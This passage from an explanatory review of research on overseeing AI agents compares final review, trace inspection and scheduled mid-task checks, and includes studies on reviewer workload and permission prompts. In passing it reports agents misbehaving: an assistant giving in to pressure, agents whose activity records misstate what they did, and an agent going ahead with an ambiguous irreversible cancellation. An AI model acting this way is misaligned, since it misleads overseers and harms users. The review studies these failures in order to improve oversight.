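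A revision that touches every earlier section gives the agent many chances to damage correct passages. Luo and Ding rule this out on average by assuming that κ is always below 1. The damage that built up over ordinary edits in DELEGATE-52 gives a better idea of the scale of the risk.

The reviewer can also be wrong, a case Luo and Ding's model excludes because its feedback always comes from someone who knows θ. Buck and colleagues found that their assistant agreed with people too readily, especially when pressed. If a reviewer of the bus report insists on an outdated electricity price, the agent may use it in every later calculation.

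### Editing the model's reasoning

A reviewer can also correct the steps a model writes on the way to its answer. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this with pointing out the mistake in conversation, after which a model would often admit the mistake and then repeat it. They also found that faulty reasoning typically starts correctly and then has clear errors in the middle. The later part may still take a sound general approach, but its content builds on those errors.

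In their method, the user edits the faulty steps and the software compares the two versions. It shortens the part before the edit, highlights the edit and deletes what follows, except for any headings. It also hides numbers outside the edit so the model is less likely to repeat its old calculation. A language model condenses the result into new instructions, and the original model tries the question again.

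Correcting the text alone was often not enough. In early tests, the model sometimes repeated its original wrong steps after a corrected one, because the edited reasoning still looked so much like the original. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues left out the extra processing (shortening, highlighting, deletion and masking), the rate of successful corrections fell by about 23%.

The full method raised the share of corrections that fixed the targeted step from 67% to 79% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 90% for Gemini 2.0 and from 71% to 83% for Claude 3.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, improved much less, from 68% to 70%. All of these models are now old. In the large tests, a program with access to reference solutions made the corrections in place of a human. On 200 of the hardest problems, its corrections led to 150 correct solutions within four rounds, compared with 172 for human correctors.

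The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of corrected text, because the two methods also left different material in the model's context. The conversation still contained the original mistake, while editing removed most of the text that might lead the model to repeat it. For the bus report, this suggests replacing the wrong definition of cost and also deleting any text that depends on it. But editing requires access to the model's reasoning, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit and invent a justification for it.

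### Self-revision after a human edit

An early test gave discouraging results about whether an agent can improve the work by itself after one correction. In *Revision Matters*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 on records of four professional designers revising app layouts. They scored the layouts with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of reference images. Lower scores are better, and the designers scored about 6.

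Without human help, the model scored 23.2 in the first round (lower is better) and 23.9 in each of the next two, when it revised its own output. A single human edit in the first round improved the score to 17.1, but it worsened to 18.0 and then 18.3 over two more rounds in which the model revised its own output. In the runs without human help, the model mostly copied its previous layouts after the first round, and 81.3% of its third-round layouts were identical to those from the second.

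The human edit revealed more than a reviewer's comment on a report usually would. Li and colleagues took it from an intermediate stage of a designer's own work, and the finished version of that work was in the reference set, so the edit gave the model part of the answer. The comparison still shows that the model kept most of the edit's benefit but couldn't build on it.

Later models are better at revising without help, at least when there is a definite right answer. When asked only to improve the answer, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had inserted. In a comparison by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7% by the second round, but only to 90.6% by the fifth. With edits to the reasoning, accuracy reached 96.8%.

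These results come from tasks other than layout design, so they don't show whether a current model would still get stuck on a layout. They suggest that self-revision now finds many execution errors, mostly in the first attempt. It helps less when an agent has misread the user's intent, because the agent can't discover that by rechecking its own figures.

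## What review of the finished work catches and misses

If the transport office reviews only the finished report, one reader has to notice the agent's misreading of "cost" while reviewing all ten sections.

The reader first judges the result, then decides whether to open the *trace*, the record of the searches, calculations and other steps the agent took. If the report is wrong, they have to find where the mistake began, which takes time, and then choose between patching the affected passages and having the agent redo everything that depends on them. A poor early judgement affects the later ones. A reader who finds the report convincing has little reason to open the trace, and one who follows an odd recommendation back but stops before reaching the original mistake will patch the wrong section.

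Few people read everything their agents produce. *Atlas* (2026), which tests a tool for reviewing agents' work, reports how 14 researchers say they handle it. Thirteen skim and concentrate on whatever looks important, 12 ask the agent follow-up questions, and only two read a run's outputs in full. Seven receive more than they can review completely. Five often or always feel unsure whether the outputs address their research goal, the kind of doubt a misread brief should raise.

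*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers in summer 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers work. The developers talked about reviewing finished code more than any other form of oversight and rarely watched an agent while it worked. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes. Some took shortcuts, such as treating a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

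The developers found the review difficult because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a bit of time working out how to change a font size. The agent might alter other parts of the code while fixing one fault, so the developers felt they had to review all of it again after each fix. An office that sends its bus report back with a single comment has the same problem unless it can compare the two versions.

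### Errors in the output and errors in the steps

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which errors people can find once an agent has finished. Twenty regular users of agents watched a replay of an agent working on an office task, then judged whether it had succeeded. In 23 sessions they had a chat window with the prompt, a progress list and the final output. In another 23 they also had a diagram of the agent's workflow, where they could open each step to see its input and output. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and in 15 of 23 with the workflow diagram.

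| What went wrong | Correct judgements with chat | Correct judgements with workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the articles meant for a team's message channel with those meant for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt didn't ask for a separate sheet of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
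| The agent read the customer reviews already on file but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The missing sheet was the easiest error to find, since anyone could spot it by comparing the output with the task. It also appeared as a missing branch in the workflow view. The error in the customer reviews was the hardest to find, because the agent had filled in the spreadsheet but one step ignored the result of another. The workflow view showed no connection between those two steps, but most participants overlooked this.

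The diagram helped little with the CV because the agent had carried out the right steps in the right order, and participants had to doubt a place name to catch the error. A record of the steps therefore seems most useful for finding faults in procedure, while faults in content require someone to check the source or know the subject. In the bus report, a missing section on repairs is visible in the output, but a guess at an electricity price the agent couldn't find may show only in the trace. A wrong yearly distance copied from a reputable-looking website may not stand out in either.

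How participants reviewed the work also mattered. Those who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who wrongly approved the CV screening had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed the agent had done the job. Comparing sources also helped people who had only the chat window. They were right in 6 of the 10 sessions in which they did so. But participants chose how to review, so part of the difference may be that careful people both compare more and judge better.

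Every task that Wu and colleagues replayed contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore show how often people find errors, but not how often they reject good work. With only four tasks, the overall percentages also depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

Spreadsheets make this kind of review harder, because the numbers hide the formulas that produced them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an Excel agent that stops whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an otherwise similar agent that worked without stopping. Sabouri and colleagues report that participants who followed the steps found errors that a later review would have missed and understood the result better.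 They conclude that people need to take part in the work and that better review afterwards won't be enough.

Sixteen people using one spreadsheet tool are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Wu and colleagues' participants took no part in the agent's work, yet they made more than twice as many correct judgements when they had a better record of it. The two findings are compatible if some errors are visible only while the agent is making a choice and anyone with a good record can find others afterwards.

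### How well people use the trace

A longer record of an agent's actions isn't necessarily better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and records its actions in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct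 answer.

Some participants believed a trace that was wrong, or saw a warning sign and didn't investigate. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely. The estimated youth price was unlikely to prompt an investigation because it led to a plausible total.

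In the second study, participants reviewed only finished work. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, read answers to web research questions and judged whether they were correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available.

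| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because the sequence of steps can be sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. The process behind the faulty bus report would also look reasonable, but a list of assumptions that included "cost means purchase price" would be more likely to expose the problem.

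The comparison is rough because each kind of summary had its own three questions, and easier questions may explain part of the difference. Participants also talked through their reasoning as they worked, which lengthened the times.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong.

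| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

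With so few participants, even these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on recognised errors includes zero, and the interval for the added confidence only just excludes it. The checklist could plausibly have raised confidence, however, because the researchers based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. An office that asks its agent to attach a checklist to the bus report would run the same risk, because an agent that has misread "cost" will still tick the box for comparing costs.

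Reviewers who had the better tools missed 11 of 24 errors in the third study and 8 of 23 in Wu and colleagues' study, even though the tasks were short and the reviewers knew their job was to check. Participants in the third study could also search the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, so ordinary reviewers may miss more.

### A comparison from drug assessment

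*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, an abstract by Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues for the ISPOR Europe 2026 health economics conference, compares final review with checks at other points. Its example is health technology assessment, in which health systems weigh the evidence on a treatment before deciding whether to pay for it. An AI-assisted process produced 100 intermediate outputs for ten cancer-drug scenarios, covering steps from framing the question to extracting evidence and checking citations. Experts found errors in 40 of the outputs and classed 14 errors as material, 21 as moderate and 5 as minor.

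| Review strategy | Errors remaining | Material errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 |
| Midpoint only, after the evidence and comparisons are in place | 14 | 0 |
| Stage-gated, with a check at each decision-critical step | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are weaker evidence against relying on final review than they look, because nobody observed reviewers catching or missing the errors. Dhaundiyal and colleagues decided beforehand which checkpoint could reasonably catch each type of error, then counted the errors each strategy would leave. The count for stage-gated review is zero only because they had assigned every error they found to at least one of its checkpoints. The calculation also depends on reviewers catching everything they reasonably could, which the participants in the two user studies plainly did not do.

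All the authors work for Evalueserve, which sells research and analytics services of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert checkpoints are valuable. They describe the work as exploratory and call for a prospective test that would also measure the experts' time. They didn't include a strategy combining midpoint and final checks, which many offices would consider first.

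Under the abstract's assumptions, final review catches 13 of the 14 material errors but only 3 of the 26 lesser ones. A client who cares mainly about the decision might accept that, but one who plans to publish the report might not. These figures depend on the doubtful assumption that serious errors are easy to see at the end. The estimated ticket price made the aquarium calculation wrong, and half the participants who received it didn't notice.

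### When finished work arrives faster than people can review it

Final review also depends on someone having time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are finished sets of code changes that developers submit for review before they join the main code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests written by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

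By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The company produced 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 but had 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
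| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback, and they approved the extra work without comment or left it to software. A reviewer can read code closely and have nothing to add. But the share of reviews with comments fell sharply while each change was getting larger, which suggests that people were examining less of the code.

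He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. After one of their AI-written changes was merged into the main code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the next week or two than a new feature. These findings could mean that much of the earlier human review had caught little, or that the automated reviewers made up for its loss. The measures may also be too coarse, as He and colleagues caution. They leave out outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and a large increase in new pull requests makes the share of reversals look smaller.

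The figures come from one company, which had many new projects and no spending limit on AI tools, and which decided for itself what code to label as AI-written. They still show that requiring review before release doesn't guarantee the same review when volume triples. If the transport office goes from one report a month to five, it needs to decide how much attention each report will get. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and setting rules in advance for which changes can be released automatically, without human review.

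### Reasons to wait until the end

The strongest reason to review finished work is that some requirements apply across several sections, and a reviewer can't test them until all of those sections exist. Suppose section 4 of the bus report assumes that a bus travels 50,000 kilometres a year and section 7 assumes 60,000. Either figure might be defensible, but a report that uses both can't give a consistent comparison. A ten-section report has 45 pairs of sections that could conflict, and a reviewer who stops the agent after section 5 can compare only ten of them.

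A reviewer also can't judge whether the recommendation follows from the evidence until the agent has written both, or whether anything is missing until the agent has finished. If the first six sections don't mention repairs, the reviewer can't tell from the text whether the agent forgot them or plans to cover them in section 8.

A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described this kind of failure in software. An agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part. Each decision might have passed its own review, but together they made the project very hard to get working. Another reason to review the finished work is that in Wan and colleagues' longest task chains, most failed runs went wrong only in the final answer.

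These are reasons to have a final review, but not to skip earlier ones. A reviewer can see a contradiction between sections 2 and 3 as soon as section 3 is written, and waiting until section 10 makes it no easier to see. Some work is almost impossible to review in parts, such as a mathematical argument whose early definitions make sense only once the reader sees how the proof uses them. The bus report isn't like that, because its second section can be clearly right or wrong on its own.

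A single review also means less reading when the work turns out to be good, and it avoids repeated interruptions. Before building PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues gave eight people an early version that paused at every step. Participants liked being able to follow the work, but too many small steps felt wordy and disrupted it. Five hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what would change later.

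Corrections during the work may also fail. Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found redirecting an agent midway inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting after section 3 still wastes less work than restarting after section 10, but someone has to be watching at that point. The developers were using agents from mid-2025, and newer ones may respond better to correction.

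Finally, a reviewer who waits doesn't spend time on things that would have changed anyway. Agents fix many of their own slips within a step or two, so a person who corrected each one as it appeared would often correct errors the agent would have fixed itself. Detailed edits to an early draft can also be wasted, because few are likely to survive if experts later rework the section as heavily as they did in the climate report.

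People also change their minds about what they want. In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants did so after seeing a partial or complete result, for example by asking for a different format. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often couldn't specify everything in advance. If the transport office had settled the layout of the report's tables after section 3, it might have changed its mind once it saw the recommendation. This is a reason to leave presentation until the end, since an agent can usually change it without redoing the analysis. It is a poor reason to wait on the meaning of "cost", because the office knew from the start what it meant by the word.

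## When a check midway saves time

A check midway saves time if it stops the agent from building on a mistake, but it wastes time if the work so far is fine. Zhou and colleagues developed a formula for deciding when an agent should stop and ask its user to check its work, and compared the schedules it produced with a single check at the end.

### How people look for an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The five tasks were planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking video game. Participants checked every step of their first task but only the end result of the other four. Most often, the agent's description of an action didn't match what it had done. In one hotel booking, for example, the activity list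 recorded the agent choosing 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

Participants usually began by comparing the final screenshot with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the history, then went through it step by step from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent repeated everything from that step onwards. Participants checked the result in all 40 trials, moved on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33.

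Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent let users take control at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look. Zhou and colleagues therefore wanted the software to choose when users should check.

### The expected time of a schedule

In their model, each step has its own per-step success rate, and after a mistake the work stays wrong until the user corrects it. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will next look after step *j*. The expected time from then until the agent has completed the whole task correctly is

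T[i, j] = C_j + P · V(j) + Σ Q_m · (D_m + F_m + R_m + V(m − 1))

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_j | Time the user takes to confirm whether the work is right after step *j* |
| P | Probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right |
| V(j) | Shortest expected time from step *j* to the end once the user has verified step *j*, or zero if *j* is the last step |
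| Q_m | Probability that the first mistake is at step *m* |
| D_m | Time to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m* |
| F_m | Time to tell the agent what went wrong |
| R_m | Time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j* |
| V(m − 1) | Shortest expected time from step *m* − 1, because the user has yet to verify the redone steps |

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. To find the best schedule, Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, the program compares every possible position for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. The program can leave out F_m, because the user has to correct each error no matter when they find it.

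In the paper's example, an agent takes five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming the work, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 4, the only remaining option is a check after step 5. This costs one unit. With probability 0.15, the user also has to inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it and check again:

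V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) ≈ 1.53

From step 3, the next check could come after step 4 or step 5. The expected time is 3.06 units with a check after step 4 and 2.39 with a check after step 5, so the program schedules the check after step 5. Repeating this comparison for each earlier step, back to the beginning, gives the full schedule.

| Last step the user has verified | Best next check | Expected time to the end |
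|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

The agent therefore stops after steps 2 and 5. The expected time is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. An early check is worthwhile here because the agent has only a 49% chance of getting both of the first two steps right. If the user finds a mistake in step 2, the next check comes after step 3.

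### A task with 12 steps

Zhou and colleagues simulated an image-editing task in which a confirmation took ten seconds, inspecting a step took three and redoing a step took ten. The table uses the same times for a 12-step task to show where the savings come from, comparing a single check after step 12 with checks after steps 4, 8 and 12. It assumes the agent makes at most one mistake, fixes it at the first attempt and then has the work confirmed again. The totals leave out the agent's first run and the time to write the correction.

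| | Steps inspected: end only / three checks | Steps redone: end only / three checks | Confirmations: end only / three checks | Total: end only / three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at step 2 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 136 s / 76 s |
| Error at step 6 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 108 s / 76 s |
| Error at step 11 | 11 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 73 s / 69 s |
| No error | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 10 s / 30 s |

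A check after step 4 saves time on an error at step 2 because the agent redoes three steps instead of 11. The user inspects two steps either way. For an error at step 11, the agent redoes two steps under both schedules. The user inspects three steps instead of 11, which saves 24 seconds, but the two extra confirmations take 20 seconds.

If each step has a 91% chance of success, the formula gives exactly these three checks. The expected time beyond the first run and the corrections is 78 seconds with these checks, 116 with a check only at the end, and 147 with a check after every step. Checking too often can be slower than waiting until the end. Frequent automated checks can also be inefficient: in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work shortened the average run from 46.4 steps to 35.9 but raised the total cost to 2.32 times the original.

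### The experiment with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent took a fixed time for each step and made mistakes that real agents had made in earlier trials. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Both versions had an error at the same position, but the content of the tasks differed, such as office supplies in one shopping list and fitness equipment in the other. Participants also did one trial without an error so that they wouldn't always expect one.

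| Task | Steps | Success per step | Mean time, end only | Mean time, intermediate checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 272.93 s | 225.33 s | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233.26 s | 215.85 s | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 313.54 s | 264.51 s | 15.64% |
| All | | | 264.70 s | 228.86 s | 13.54% |

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they added 4.5%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Several found it disorienting to discover an error at the end because they didn't know which step to examine first.

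The published statistics contain one unresolved discrepancy. The overall test implies 144 pairs of trials, three per participant, but the Overcooked test implies 41 pairs instead of 48. The Overcooked result is also less certain than the others (p = 0.044).

The 13.54% also appears to leave out the error-free trials, judging by the total of 144 pairs. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only slow them down. If the extra checks added 20 seconds to each of those runs, as in the 12-step example, the average saving would fall from 36 seconds to about 17. The saving would rise again because some real runs would contain several errors and because the first error would come early more often than late. In a 12-step task with 91% success per step, 46% of first errors fall in the first four steps and 22% in the last four.

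### Waiting time and the user's own time

Participants spent most of the average trial waiting for the agent, whose work took up 78% of the time. Confirmation took 13% and diagnosis 9%. Zhou and colleagues report that intermediate checks reduced the time spent on diagnosis by 17% and on redoing work by 22%. The published averages seem to add up only if the 22% applies to all the time the agent spent working. On that reading, participants waited about 48 seconds less and spent four seconds less on diagnosis, but about 17 seconds more on confirmations. The task therefore finished sooner, but participants themselves worked 12 or 13 seconds longer.

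The 12-step example gives the same result if the user's waiting time doesn't count. The user then spends less time with a single check than with three if the error is at step 2 (26 seconds versus 46), but more if it is at step 11 (53 seconds versus 49).

Waiting for an agent to finish has drawbacks, though. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Eleven switched to other work while an agent was running, but this broke up their attention and they lost track of the agent's task. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, which felt like wasted time. One caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it.

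Zhou and colleagues' participants had nothing else to do during their 15-minute sessions. If someone at the transport office has switched to other work when the agent stops after section 3, the agent may have to wait for them to return, and the report could take longer than it would without the stop. Intermediate checks therefore make most sense when the office needs the report quickly and someone is available to answer.

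### Errors that disappear or stay local

In the model, every error is permanent, and the agent must redo everything after it. This fits the misreading of "cost" in the bus report, which affects all the later sections, but it overstates the time an early check saves when an error affects only one step. In the shopping task, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock. When the participant marked the mistake, the software made the agent redo every later step, even though the other items might have been right. If the agent had to redo only the faulty step, an early check in the 12-step example would not reduce the amount of redone work, and the two extra confirmations would still take 20 seconds.

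Real agents also repair some of their own mistakes, as they did in the desktop tests described earlier. In three of the Overcooked trials in the first study, participants saw that the result was wrong but never found the first error, because they expected the agent to have corrected itself later. The simulated agent in the main experiment couldn't correct itself. An agent that repairs its own mistakes needs fewer checks than the formula gives.

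### Checks that miss the error

The model assumes that every check reveals whether the work is right. Suppose instead that a user who checks after step 4 has only a 50% chance of noticing the error at step 2. If they miss it, they have the same chance after step 8, and they always find it at the end. The agent then redoes an average of six steps instead of three. Diagnosis also gets harder. The model assumes that users search only the steps after the last check, so a user who wrongly approved the work at step 4 would start at step 5 and never reach the mistake.

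Frequent prompts can make people miss far more than half of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most such prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects.

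People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully, and a checkpoint shows them a piece of work rather than the single command in a permission prompt. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though those rates don't measure how many bad plans they approve. Even with good records, people tend to check the parts that are easy to judge, such as arithmetic, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw them miss errors elsewhere as a result.

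The formula could include a detection rate, but that rate would probably depend on the schedule of checks. Zhou and colleagues found that each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because participants had only the latest steps to consider. A few checks could therefore improve attention, while dozens could reduce it.

The model also treats everything before a successful check as correct, so a reviewer never has to reopen an approved section because a later one contradicts it.

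### Other ways to place the checks

The experiment compared the formula only with a single check at the end, so it can't show that the formula beats a simpler rule, such as a check every four steps. It also didn't test an agent that stops when it is unsure, which Claude Code already does to some extent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it.

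Zhou and colleagues simulated random policies in which each step had a fixed probability of becoming a checkpoint. They varied that probability so that the expected number of checks ranged from about one per task to one per step, and ran each policy 5,000 times with the success rates and times from the experiment. In all three tasks, total time was high with very few checks, fell as checks became more common, then rose again. The formula's schedule took slightly less time than the best random policy.

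Choosing a sensible number of checks therefore produced most of the saving, and choosing their exact positions added a little. The simulations assume, as the formula does, that errors are permanent and detection is perfect, so they can't show whether the formula's schedules would still be better when those assumptions fail. All the steps in a task also had the same success rate, so the formula had fewer differences between steps to use when placing checks.

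Where the checks fall should matter more when some steps are riskier than others. In another simulation, the agent had a 90% chance of success at each of the first five steps, 75% at each of the next four and 95% at each of the last seven, and the formula placed more checks among the four weak steps. It spaced later checks further apart when they took longer, and left longer gaps when diagnosing or redoing work was quick. An office therefore has less reason to interrupt an agent that can redo a section in seconds than one that needs an hour.

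### As agents become more reliable

Zhou and colleagues varied the per-step success rate in a 16-step task from 60% to 99%. At 70% or below, the formula placed a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

In the 12-step example, one extra check after step 6 takes ten seconds. It saves 60 seconds of redoing if there is an error in the first six steps, and 18 seconds of inspection if there is one in the last six. If an error is equally likely at any step, the check saves an average of 39 seconds per run with an error. It therefore saves time overall only if more than about 26% of runs contain an error, which corresponds to a success rate below about 97.6% per step. At 99% per step, only 11% of runs contain an error, and the ten-second check saves an average of 4.4 seconds.

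A more reliable agent may need just as many checks if its user gives it longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a 100-step task still has a 63% chance of containing an error, and an early error could mean redoing nearly all the work.

The formula also needs a success rate for the user's tasks, which a benchmark may overstate. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark figure and updating it as the user accepts or corrects the agent's steps. People's own impressions can be unreliable. Participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, but the agent's success rate per step was lowest on that task.

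Claude Code users check less as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to stop routinely approving actions and instead step in when something looks wrong, which requires them to watch the work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

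### Actions that nobody can undo

So far, finding an error late has only meant spending time redoing the work, but some actions can't be undone. Suppose the bus agent misreads "cost" in section 2 and, after section 3, emails suppliers to accept a binding offer for diesel buses. A reviewer of the finished report can correct all ten sections, but the city has still accepted the offer.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action can also limit which corrections remain possible later, so the harm it does includes its effects on later steps. Telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellation requests that could match more than one item. Under one test condition, in 63% of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation had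 already gone through.

The average error rate determines how often routine checks are worthwhile, but it isn't a reason to delay this check until after the action. A ten-second check that always catches a mistake is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake times the resulting loss, measured in time, exceeds ten seconds. With a 1% chance of error, the loss only has to exceed the value of about 17 minutes of someone's time. At 0.1%, the threshold is about 2.8 hours, which a payment to the wrong company could easily exceed. The average may also be a poor guide to the action in question, since an agent that is right in 99% of its searches and calculations could be much worse at deciding whether to accept an offer. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

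Software can apply such a rule without stopping at every step. *Magentic-UI* (2025) labels each type of action in advance. The agent always asks for approval before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never before a harmless one, such as scrolling. Clicking a button could be either, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare enough for people to give each one proper attention. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models as irreversible, although it relied on Claude for the classifications and couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated. Some evidence also suggests that pausing before one improves judgement. In *When Friction Helps* (2026), people made better decisions when they had to confirm a blockchain transaction immediately before committing to it, and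 a third of them cancelled at least one move when asked to confirm. However, they were reviewing their own choices, and someone reviewing an agent's choice needs to see the reasons for it. Before the bus agent accepts an offer, the reviewer should see the definition of cost and the comparison behind the choice as well as the email.

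## Where to place a limited number of checks

If the transport office can spare its reviewer only three times while the agent writes the ten-section bus report, it has to choose when to check. Zhou and colleagues place checks so that the work finishes sooner. They note that engineers have long solved similar problems for railway tracks, drains and factories by weighing the labour of an inspection against the consequences of a fault. Luo and Ding instead fix the number of checks and look for the positions that give the best result for the least reading.

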